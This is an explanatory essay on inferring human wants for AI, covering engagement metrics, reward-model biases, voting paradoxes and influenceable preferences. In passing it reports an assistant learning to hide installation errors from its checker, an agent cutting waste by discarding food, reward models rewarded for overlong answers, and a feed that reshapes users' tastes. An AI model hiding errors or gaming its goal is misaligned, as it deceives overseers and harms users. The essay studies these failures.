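Social media companies have tried to infer people's wants from behaviour on a much larger scale. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a post, share it or spend at least two minutes on it. Such measures are rough even without cases like Ruth's. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points out that the length of a video affects how long people watch it. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after a minute has watched for longer than someone who enjoyed all of a 20-second one.

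Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the companies to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, so the host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling a salad bowl would probably have been fine. The host means well in both cases but makes the mistake of assuming that guests want more of whatever they eat.

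Their mathematical model divides a person into an impulsive side and a reflective side. Suppose Ruth's reflective side wants to watch ten videos on average. Each is worth 2 to her, and she could have spent the time on something worth 1, so she gains 1 per video. Once she has had enough, more videos are worth nothing to her, but each video has a probability *p* of hooking her into another. On average she then watches *p*/(1 − *p*) extra videos and loses 1 on each.

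If *p* is zero, she watches 10 videos and gains 10. If it is 0.8, she watches 14 and gains 6, and if it is 0.9, she watches 19 and gains only 1. If it is slightly higher still, a visit leaves her worse off, and she stops using the site. Until then, the company sees her sessions getting longer. It would see the same thing if better videos had made her reflective side want 19 of them, but then she would gain 19. The company can't tell from the length of a session which of these has happened.

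The model shows how engagement could mislead a company that cared only about its users' happiness, but it contains no data on how often this happens. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected such data from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they gathered the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

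Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a common measure of how much ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Both differences are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet picked by the algorithm would get a higher rating than one from the chronological feed about 45% of the time. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so engagement was a particularly poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

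The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and people don't normally rate about 20 tweets in a row when they use the site. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar gap in another study. When people chose which values their feeds should promote, the resulting order did not correlate with that of their engagement-based feeds.

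A longer experiment on the same site, now called X, measured wellbeing as well as engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. Wellbeing depends on much more than a social media feed, so people may still have preferred the algorithm's posts. The algorithm also led people to follow new accounts, so their later choices partly reflected what it had already shown them.

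To choose what to show people, TikTok relies heavily on how long they watch each video, but it also lets them mark videos as "Not Interested". To test how much this helps, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, created automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so that they could treat identical accounts differently. Some accounts skipped each of the next 200 videos, while others marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic, and marking them usually worked better, but TikTok puts the option in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

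Some accounts then began watching the topic again, and many soon had feeds full of it. This happened less often with sports betting than with cooking or fitness. Software controlled the accounts, so the experiment can't show what real users wanted. A person who returned to cooking videos might have changed her mind, or she might have been like Ruth, who told everyone she was dieting and then ate cake. Either way, she might have to keep telling TikTok that she wasn't interested.

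### Assuming how people go wrong

One approach is to assume that people make a particular kind of mistake. Many people give too little weight to the future, for example. Suppose Ruth eats a slice of cake that gives her pleasure worth 6 but later harms her health. If she weighed the two correctly, we can infer that the harm is at most 6. If she counted later harm at half its real size, the harm could be as high as 12, twice the pleasure.

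Her shopping can narrow this down. When she writes her shopping list in the morning, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so she discounts them equally. If she leaves cake off the list and then buys it in the evening, the harm must be between 6 and 12. A machine that assumed this would stop buying cake.

Another machine could infer from the same two choices that Ruth wants cake in the evening but not in the morning, and that neither choice is a mistake. Choosing between these explanations means choosing which of Ruth's wants to serve. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make this choice in their model by treating the reflective side's wants as the person's real ones. Many people would agree about cake, but fewer might agree about someone who plans to work all weekend and goes dancing instead.

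The choice of assumption also affects what a machine learns when people make no mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is heading straight for a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The usual method assumes that people add up the good and bad things within each clip, so it predicts that they will prefer the first, which contains no damage. Most people would presumably prefer the second because the driver did the right thing. A machine using the usual method might infer from that choice that people don't mind scrapes.

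Knox and colleagues assumed instead that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best decisions. This assumption predicted real people's choices in a simple game better than the usual one, and machines trained with it behaved more as people wanted. But accurate predictions alone can't show that a machine has understood someone's wants, because every row in Ruth's table predicts her behaviour perfectly. The game was a better test because the researchers had set its true rewards themselves.

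### Learning mistakes where the goal is known

A machine could also study people's mistakes when it already knows what they are trying to do. If Ruth plays chess online, she presumably wants to win, and a chess program can identify her blunders. If she makes twice as many after ten at night, tiredness may also help explain the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann call one early attempt to learn how a person makes decisions promising. The method starts by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors, then adjusts that assumption to fit their systematic mistakes.

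A person's mistakes in one area may not resemble their mistakes in another. Ruth may play chess badly when she is tired but eat cake because she is lonely. The machine also has to be right about her goal, because she may be blundering on purpose if she is playing her young nephew.

Researchers can sometimes measure one influence on behaviour without knowing anyone's goal. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same social media posts in different orders. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, although people rated their quality about the same and rarely mentioned the order to explain their choices. A company could correct for this by treating 60 clicks on a low post as roughly equal to 100 on a high one. This assumes that being at the top doesn't make people want a post more, which few would dispute. The method is useful for influences that researchers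 can vary at random, which is much easier with the order of posts than with loneliness.

### Asking people

The simplest remedy is to ask Ruth what she wants. In theory, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because speaking is also behaviour. A policy includes what she says as well as what she eats, and she might be trying to impress her friends by saying that she is dieting. The machine has to assume that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to mislead anyone. This is a fairly mild assumption, and conversation would hardly be possible without it.

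Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common in both feeds. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided. But users hadn't asked for this rule, so it partly reflected the researchers' idea of a good feed.

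People may also find it easier to describe a good feed than to choose one for themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people with particular values. The results suggest that feeds could improve if companies ranked them by stated preferences as well as engagement. But the participants were designing feeds for other people, which they would not have to read themselves when tired.

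Companies also have far fewer survey answers than records of behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to check when behaviour is a good guide to what people want. If people who watch for longer also say they are happier with how they spent their time, the company can trust watching time more. If satisfaction rises with watching time at first and then falls, the videos are probably worth watching but hard to stop watching. The company could also offer a break, which gives people who are watching on impulse a chance to leave while those who still want to watch carry on. If many people leave then, long sessions are poor evidence that people want more.

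Corrections help only if people know what they are correcting. The person checking the installation log could ask the assistant whether it had hidden any errors, but training on her choices might already have taught it to hide them. Lang and colleagues say that getting an AI system to reveal what it knows in such cases is an unsolved problem.

People work out one another's wants every day from the same kinds of evidence. A friend who hears Ruth talk about her diet and then sees her eat cake will probably guess that she is finding the diet hard, and other friends will probably guess the same. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and mistakes that they didn't get from observation alone. A machine would need to get similar assumptions from somewhere and to recognise when Ruth's friends disagreed.

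## What the internet can and cannot teach AI about human wants

Suppose Ruth eats cake every night while telling her friends she is dieting. A machine that only watched her behaviour couldn't tell whether she wants the cake, eats it out of habit, or gives in to temptation. But if she writes on a forum that she ate the cake again, didn't even enjoy it, and wishes her flatmate would stop buying it, anyone who reads the post can make a good guess.

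Ruth may only want sympathy, but the replies she gets are evidence too. One person tells her not to be so hard on herself, and another suggests freezing the cake in single slices. Both assume that she has slipped and isn't trying to make herself miserable. Text like this contains the assumptions that an observer of behaviour lacks, and language models learn from a huge amount of it in pretraining.

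### Reasons that behaviour leaves out

Stuart Russell, who wants machines to learn people's preferences mainly from their choices, also expects them to learn from books. In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), he predicted that machines would soon read everything people have ever written. He said most of it is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it, so machines can learn a great deal from it.

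Russell mentions the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to a computer program. Lee chose moves that led to defeat, but he didn't want to lose. To work that out from the moves alone, a machine would need a model of how far ahead a person can think. It could also read a newspaper report of the match. Russell's other example is a passport official who takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school. A machine with information only about the bribes might infer that he was greedy, but if it also had information about his reasons, it could help with his children's schooling.

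In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell adds that novels show characters' choices and sometimes their motives. Novelists make up both, so novels are better evidence of what readers find believable than of how often people behave as the characters do.

Advice forums contain real people's reasons rather than ones invented for stories. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. For a user who couldn't decide whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, it chose "fulfilment" for moving and "stability" for staying. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%. In the men's, women's and friendship forums, the most common conflicts were between security and either respect or connection.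 In the careers forum, people more often had to choose between stability and growth.

If that user stayed, their address record would show no move, much like that of a neighbour who had never thought of leaving. The post shows what the user gave up by staying. But the method allows only one value per option, while people often have several reasons for a choice and may leave some out of a public post.

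### Knowing what people want and acting on it

For years, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned that human values are too complicated to write down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, imagined a man asking a genie to get his mother out of a burning building and the genie throwing her out. His colleague Nate Soares gave the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

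Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made part of this problem much easier. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett claimed that it understood human values and also that people could use that understanding, which they couldn't do if it lied or refused to answer. Someone could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good or bad, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. A developer could then use those answers as a reward function. Barnett added that this wouldn't make any machine care about the answers.

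A year later Barnett said he had been careless with his wording and restated the point. People around 2015 had expected AI to pursue a slightly faulty goal to its logical extreme, but language models generally follow instructions as users intend.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted a very capable machine could predict what people would approve of. He thinks the difficulty is getting the machine to pursue those things. The complexity of human values matters because a complicated goal is much harder to give a machine than a simple one, even if the machine can identify the goal exactly.

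One reader of Barnett's essay summarised his position this way: the goal is now short to write down, because a program only has to ask GPT what is good. Another replied that a program could also phone a random person and ask, and nobody thinks that would make a powerful AI safe. Barnett's supporters objected that a stranger would lack context and think too slowly, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

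It is also hard to show that a model merely predicts human values. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4 might be hiding different motives, but finds it more plausible that its training simply worked. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position, arguing that a model can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but that because models learn such concepts so early, they are more likely to be motivated by them. One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, thinks current models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem is making powerful ones care reliably. He would be more optimistic if developers could build a model that users couldn't trick into ignoring its rules, without relying on extra filters.

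Barnett is right about ordinary requests. Every day, language models handle requests that the genie would have ruined. But Mona, the agent that ran the Stockholm café, reduced waste by getting rid of the food. If someone had asked the model behind Mona whether office workers want lunch, it would almost certainly have said yes. Mona had a goal and some figures, but nothing made it check what the customers wanted.

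Another problem is that a planner using a model's answers as a reward function would search for whatever outcome the model rated highest, and some outcomes might rate highly because of a flaw in the model. Wiliński and colleagues' small model learned to write overlong answers in this way. An ordinary person's judgment is good enough for questions that ordinary people ask, but a planner would also ask the model about ways of life that nobody has tried or written about.

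### Predicting particular people

A model could know what people generally want and still be wrong about a particular person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model could predict individuals' answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions from a long-running social survey as it thought that person would.

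The model matched about 69% of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their earlier answers, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were. A model given only facts such as age, sex and race was 71% as accurate as they were. The interviews helped, but most of the model's success came from what it had already learned about Americans in the same demographic groups.

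Companies now sell similar simulations of customers, often called digital twins. In 2025 researchers at Columbia University, including Olivier Toubia, compared people with twins built from hundreds of each person's earlier answers. Across 19 new studies and 164 measures, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

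This result is compatible with Park's. Suppose 80 of a café's 100 customers want bread with their soup. A model that predicts "bread" for everyone is right 80% of the time, but it doesn't identify the 20 customers who don't want any. That may be enough for a baker deciding how many rolls to make, but an agent using this model to order lunch for one of the 20 would get the order wrong every day.

Models can also be consistent without being right. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on predicting the emoji that went with a tweet. Both often repeated the same wrong answer. GPT-4o's consistency was 39 percentage points higher than its accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3's was 53 points higher. Someone who checked such a model by asking it the same question twice would trust it too much.

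Park's results also depended on two hours of conversation that was not on the internet. In Anthropic's market, where interviews took less than ten minutes, one agent bought its user a snowboard he already had. A model can learn from the web what snowboarders like, but usually not what a particular snowboarder already owns.

### Who writes

About 2.2 billion people did not use the internet in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A model learns what these people want mostly from journalists, aid workers and officials who wrote about them. Many people who are online also rarely post anything public.

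Languages are represented even more unevenly. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, collects web pages that many AI developers use for pretraining. More than 40% of its pages are in English and only about 0.2% are in Hindi, though roughly 600 million people, or 7% of the world's population, speak Hindi. Many Hindi speakers also write in English, and many do most of their writing in private messages, which crawlers can't collect. A model may therefore learn a lot about how educated Indians argue with strangers and much less about how a family in a village decides what to buy.

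Zhang and colleagues compared 106 language models with people from many countries. They converted about 95,000 responses to the World Values Survey, collected between 2017 and 2022, into scores for ten kinds of value, such as security, tradition and power. They then gave each model 150,000 queries covering 625 scenarios and scored the answers on the same ten scales.

The researchers measured the distance between two groups by how far apart their averages are and how differently their members vary. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the country they resembled most. Differences in the averages accounted for about 92% of the gap, measured by squared distance. Of 21 models they examined in more detail, 11 also varied less than the people of any country.

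Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types. Many of the large commercial models came closest to the rarest type, the about one in ten people who highly value excitement, power and making their own choices. If such a model planned evening activities for a town by its own defaults, it might offer too many new experiences to people who would rather see their relatives.

However, the comparison is between variation among a country's people and variation across repeated queries to the same model. A very consistent person would also vary less than a country. The models responded to designed scenarios while the people answered a survey, so some of the distance may come from differences in the questions. More importantly, the comparison measures the answers a model gives by default. A model whose default answers match no country's might still predict quite well what a retired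 farmer in Morocco would say, if asked.

Chen and colleagues found a similar tilt when they gave the Reddit dilemmas to three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every pair of values, they counted how often a model chose an option with one value over an option with the other. All three models chose care for others and connection least often. They chose exploration and growth over these values more often than not in all four forums, although one model's result in the men's forum could have been chance.

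That pattern might worry someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a friend for a new job, but Reddit users may lean the same way. The researchers didn't compare the models' choices with what the people who wrote or replied to the posts thought was best, so the study shows more clearly that the models agree with one another than that they disagree with people.

### What people can't put into words

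Readers often know which of two stories they prefer without being able to explain why. Hayek's followers make a similar point about bakers, who can feel when dough is ready. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's judgment is lost when someone turns it into written criteria.

They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments that people had already made about them. Readers had voted on jokes and stories, editors had put articles on a homepage, conferences had accepted papers, and programmers had approved changes to software. For 42 kinds of judgment, the researchers then compared three ways of predicting it:

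- **Verifiable:** a computer program checks simple facts, such as how many failed tests a software change fixes.
- **Articulable:** a language model also applies criteria described in words, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives.
- **Full:** a model also trains directly on the texts and the judgments, so nobody has to say why people preferred one text to another.

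If the full model predicts better than the written criteria, the difference is what the researchers call the articulability gap. Someone could object that they simply hadn't thought of the right criteria. They used several programs to search for criteria and estimated what the search had missed. If the last round of searching improved predictions by *G*, and a share μ of the criteria it proposed were new, the estimate for the rest is:

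*G* × μ / (1 − μ)

For example, if the last round added 2 points and a fifth of its criteria were new, the criteria still undiscovered would be worth about 2 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.5 points. The researchers then added an allowance for a few rare but valuable criteria.

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in creative writing and peer review. The paper gives the same lower range for humour but also calls humour highly articulable, so its category is unclear. Even in maths, the gap was between 8% and 26%, depending on the task. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, and votes by the public were the hardest to put into words.

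Spangher and colleagues say they ruled out several explanations for the gap other than tacit knowledge, but they don't claim to have proved that the gap consists of tacit knowledge. The percentages also leave out anything even the full model couldn't predict, including one person's private taste.

The full model learned its extra skill from public records, so the internet can teach some things that nobody can explain. It can do this only when it contains both the work and people's choices about it. The internet has millions of stories with votes attached, but for a loaf of bread it has at most a photograph and a review, and neither contains the smell that made a customer choose one bakery over another.

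Written criteria can also do damage. When the researchers gave them more weight in a model, its predictions reflected less of what people wanted but hadn't put into words. Giving more weight to those unstated preferences didn't cause a similar loss of the written ones. A planner that judged bakeries by crust, weight and salt could gradually end up with bread that scored well but that fewer people wanted to eat.

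### When people wrote it

Text records what people wanted when they wrote it. A thousand reviews may praise a bakery that has since changed owners. Before 2020, most office workers had never worked from home for months, so what they wrote about it was largely guesswork. A model can search the web for newer pages, which helps with facts such as opening hours but helps less when the model relies on an outdated assumption without checking it.

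New pages are also a worse source than they used to be. In 2025 the marketing company Graphite estimated that AI had written about half of the new English-language articles in a sample from Common Crawl. The estimate relies on detection software, which makes mistakes, and many of these articles probably have few readers. But a model that trains on them learns partly from earlier models' guesses about people. If a chatbot writes a thousand travel guides that wrongly assume everyone likes new experiences, a later model could treat the guides as evidence that everyone does.

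Many of the sites where people do write have asked AI companies not to collect their text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a widely used collection of training text. Within about a year, site owners had put at least 5% of its text off limits to AI crawlers, including at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Some companies ignore such requests or pay for access. A developer that does neither will end up with older text and a larger share of pages from unmaintained sites.

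### What later training can repair

Developers could fill some of these gaps by asking people directly. In preference training, they could hire raters who speak Hindi, ask about this year's events, and let raters pick the better answer without explaining why. Whether this works depends on how much the raters' choices can change what the model has already learned.

Developers make the scoring model, usually called a reward model, by taking a pretrained language model and adjusting it to give scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half asking about the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asking about the worst. They looked at how each model scored two groups of words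 from a list that psychologists had tested. One group concerns "agency", such as success and ability, and the other "communion", such as love and family.

Among answers to the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. The Gemma models' ten top-scoring words included an average of five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same human comparisons, so differences between raters can't explain why the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

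The researchers found the same difference in the language models underneath, including versions that had only been through pretraining. They also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward function. In theory, training on a reward multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. Working backwards, if one model gives an answer probability *p* and another gives it *q*, the reward that would turn the first model into the second is, apart from a constant and a choice of scale:

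reward = log(*q*/*p*)

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%. The reward is ln 4, or 1.39. But a meaningless string that Gemma would produce once in a billion times and Llama once in a million would get ln 1,000, or 6.9, even though both models would almost never say it. The researchers therefore multiplied each reward by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then gets 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35, and the string gets almost nothing.

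When they applied this to the real models, "Freedom" ranked first in the whole vocabulary for Llama, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models they compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models to see whether more human comparisons would close the gap. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank early in training and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Llama and Gemma came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's reward models still had a wide gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

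Giving one-word answers to a vague question is very different from deciding where a city's bakeries should go, and the researchers trained only small models themselves. But the experiment shows that training on human raters' comparisons can leave an earlier bias in place. This is probably most likely on subjects the comparisons rarely cover, such as love and freedom, because comparing two answers about a spreadsheet gives a model little information about them.

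Later training can also exaggerate the opinions in its examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans. They made 11 sets of training examples, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then trained three small language models in five ways. All five began with copying example answers. Some then added learning from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), from rewards for answers the model produced itself (GRPO), or from both.

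The researchers measured the result by counting how often a model gave each group's majority answer. If it gave the Democratic answer to 80 questions and the Republican answer to 20, its agreement score was 0.8. If 70% of its training examples had been Democratic, it had amplified the imbalance by 0.1.

All five kinds of training amplified the imbalance on questions the examples covered. A model that has learned that 70% of people say yes will say yes every time if it always gives the most likely answer. Always choosing the most likely answer can't be the whole explanation, because the amplification remained when the researchers looked at the probability the model gave to every option. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the training examples. Training also moved the models' answers on questions the examples didn't cover, but by less.

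Suppose 70% of a city's written opinions support opening shops on Sundays and 30% favor a quiet Sunday. A model trained on them might produce the majority view nearly every time, and the minority view would almost disappear from its answers. The web already contains more text from some groups than from others, so this would widen an existing gap.

A model could be corrected afterwards, but success depended on the method. In one set of tests, another round of training on examples to copy, split roughly evenly between the two parties, brought every model back to agreeing equally with both. With DPO, an even mix left models near their earlier position, and strongly one-sided models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. For some starting points, no mix worked if the training included GRPO. The methods that gave the most predictable control were also among those that amplified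 imbalances most.

Preferences that a model acquired early were harder to shift. In one test, the researchers tried to override models' political answers while they were responding. Models that had leaned Republican from the first stage of training changed 2% of their answers, compared with 10% for models that had started neutral and become Republican later. Liu and colleagues also found that a model can pass its leanings on to another model that learns from its answers, even if none of those answers concern opinions. A developer who trains a cheap model on a better model's output could therefore import political views without seeing any in the data.

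These experiments used small models and treated each group as if everyone in it agreed with the majority. They also had an obvious target, which was equal agreement with two groups the researchers had chosen. A developer who balanced a model between Democrats and Republicans could still leave it tilted towards graduates or churchgoers. Hiring more raters won't settle which groups to balance, because the developer has to decide that before choosing whom to hire.

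## The case against making preferences the target

Even if an AI system could correctly predict how every person in a city would rank any two outcomes, and could tell when their actions were mistakes, it would still have to decide what to do when people wanted different things or when one person's preferences changed over time. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that such a system should aim at something other than satisfying preferences, however well it can predict them.

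### When people want different things

A city has one empty building and could turn it into a bakery (A), a library (B) or a clinic (C). Three council members rank the options:

- Ana: A over B over C
- Ben: B over C over A
- Carla: C over A over B

Ana and Carla prefer the bakery to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the clinic, and Ben and Carla prefer the clinic to the bakery. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. An AI planner that knew all three rankings perfectly would have the same power.

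In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking while meeting four basic conditions. The rule must work whatever people's rankings are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person can always get their way.

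Some ways around this result need only rankings. If the council is choosing a closing time, and everyone prefers times closer to their own favourite, the middle favourite beats every other time in a majority vote. But a bakery, a library and a clinic have no natural order, so this method isn't guaranteed to work for them.

Another way is to let a third option affect how the group ranks the other two. The Borda count does this by awarding points for rank, such as two for first place and one for second. Suppose three people rank the bakery over the library over the clinic, and two rank the library over the clinic over the bakery. The library wins with 7 points to the bakery's 6. If the clinic drops out, the bakery beats the library by three votes to two, though nobody has changed how they rank those two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof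 that preference training, when it combines many raters' picks, amounts to a Borda count. How a model learns to rank two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw.

Adding up how strongly people want each option also avoids cycles, but it requires comparing strength between people. Suppose Ana values the bakery at 10, the library at 4 and the clinic at 0. Ben values the library at 10, the clinic at 6 and the bakery at 0, and Carla values the clinic at 10, the bakery at 7 and the library at 0. The bakery wins with 17, against 16 for the clinic and 14 for the library. But Ben would make the same choices if all his numbers were twice as large, and the library would then win with 24. Giving priority to the worst off also requires comparing people, but by how well off they are.

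The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding. Suppose that everyone chooses consistently under uncertainty and shares the same beliefs, that the AI is consistent too, and that it goes along with any preference everyone shares. Harsanyi proved that the AI's value for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of each person's value for it:

U = *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂ + … + *w*ₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should assume an equal chance of being each one. But equal weights have no meaning until someone puts Ana's and Ben's numbers on the same scale.

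Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that one person's severe illness matters more than another's discomfort in a mask, but they say that preferences alone can't morally justify such comparisons. A defender of preferences can fairly reply that a council makes these comparisons whenever it chooses a clinic over a library, and that an AI would at least make them openly. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

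### How far people differ about AI

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them how an AI model should always behave. Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness. The next most common request, made by 23%, was for the model to be helpful and friendly.

People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by experts, others wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted views that experts or the public reject. Of the people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% were against, and some people called the restrictions censorship.

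These figures don't measure disagreement very well. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness probably still doesn't want to be lied to. All the participants were English-speaking online workers. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately about which values the answers contained.

Many of these conflicts would disappear if each person had a different chatbot, since one could be chatty and another curt. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that developers consider more personalisation. That would work less well for safety restrictions, because a user who gets dangerous instructions can harm other people, and it wouldn't work at all for the city's one empty building. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on AI systems that serve many people, reports that no single objective can satisfy everyone.

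### When AI can change what people want

In the usual model of an AI system, its actions change the world and one fixed reward function scores the results. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the system's actions can change the person too. At each moment the person is in a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The model also gives the probability that each action will move the person into another state. If one plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it. Otherwise someone has to decide which reward functions count.

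Suppose Dora's news feed can show her either local news or celebrity quarrels each day. Today she values a day of local news at 5 and a day of quarrels at −5. After one day of quarrels she gets hooked, and she then values quarrels at 8 and local news at 1. Over ten days, the two plans score as follows:

| Whose wants count | Local news every day | Quarrels every day |
|---|---|---|
| Dora as she is today | 50 | −50 |
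| Dora once she is hooked | 10 | 80 |
| Dora as she is on each day | 50 | 67 |

The feed should show local news if it is judged by what Dora wants today, but quarrels if it is judged by what she will want tomorrow. In the last row, quarrels score −5 on the first day and 8 on each of the other nine. A system that used this row and planned four days ahead would choose local news, by 20 to 19. If it planned five days ahead, it would choose quarrels, by 27 to 25, and would change Dora's tastes without anyone having told it to.

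If the quarrels were replaced with science reporting, which Dora found dull at first and later loved, most people would call the change education, even though all the numbers could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling an example about a man whose feed could turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Their model assumes that the system already knows every reward function and how its actions would change them, so better knowledge of people's wants wouldn't settle the question.

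They compare eight rules for deciding whose wants should count, and each has problems. Counting the person's wants at each moment can favour the quarrels. Counting only their final wants is worse, since even a single day of quarrels then scores 8 against 5. Counting their initial wants would protect Dora, but if she had been hooked at the start, this rule would have favoured keeping her hooked. It can also leave people miserable, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, where a man longs to be a poet and an assistant that helped him become one would make him hate his life.

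A system could aim to satisfy the wants people would have developed without it, but it would give up the chance to improve them. If it had to avoid changing people's wants at all, it might do almost nothing. A system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it does not account for the disappointment that follows. If developers choose one set of wants as the correct one, they are deciding what other people should want.

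The remaining rule allows a plan only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having no system. Dora's feed could show local news every day, since she values it above zero in both states. But it could also show quarrels on up to five days in ten, because today's Dora would still be no worse off than with no feed. In the conspiracy example, the rule allows only doing nothing.

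Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind this model, wants machines to satisfy people's preferences, and he and his colleagues don't give up on that goal. They point out that people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it. They also suggest allowing for people's preferences about how their own preferences change. Dora might welcome new interests but object to a feed that gets her hooked. Taking that objection into account would help, as long as the feed couldn't change it too.

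### How well AI changes people's minds

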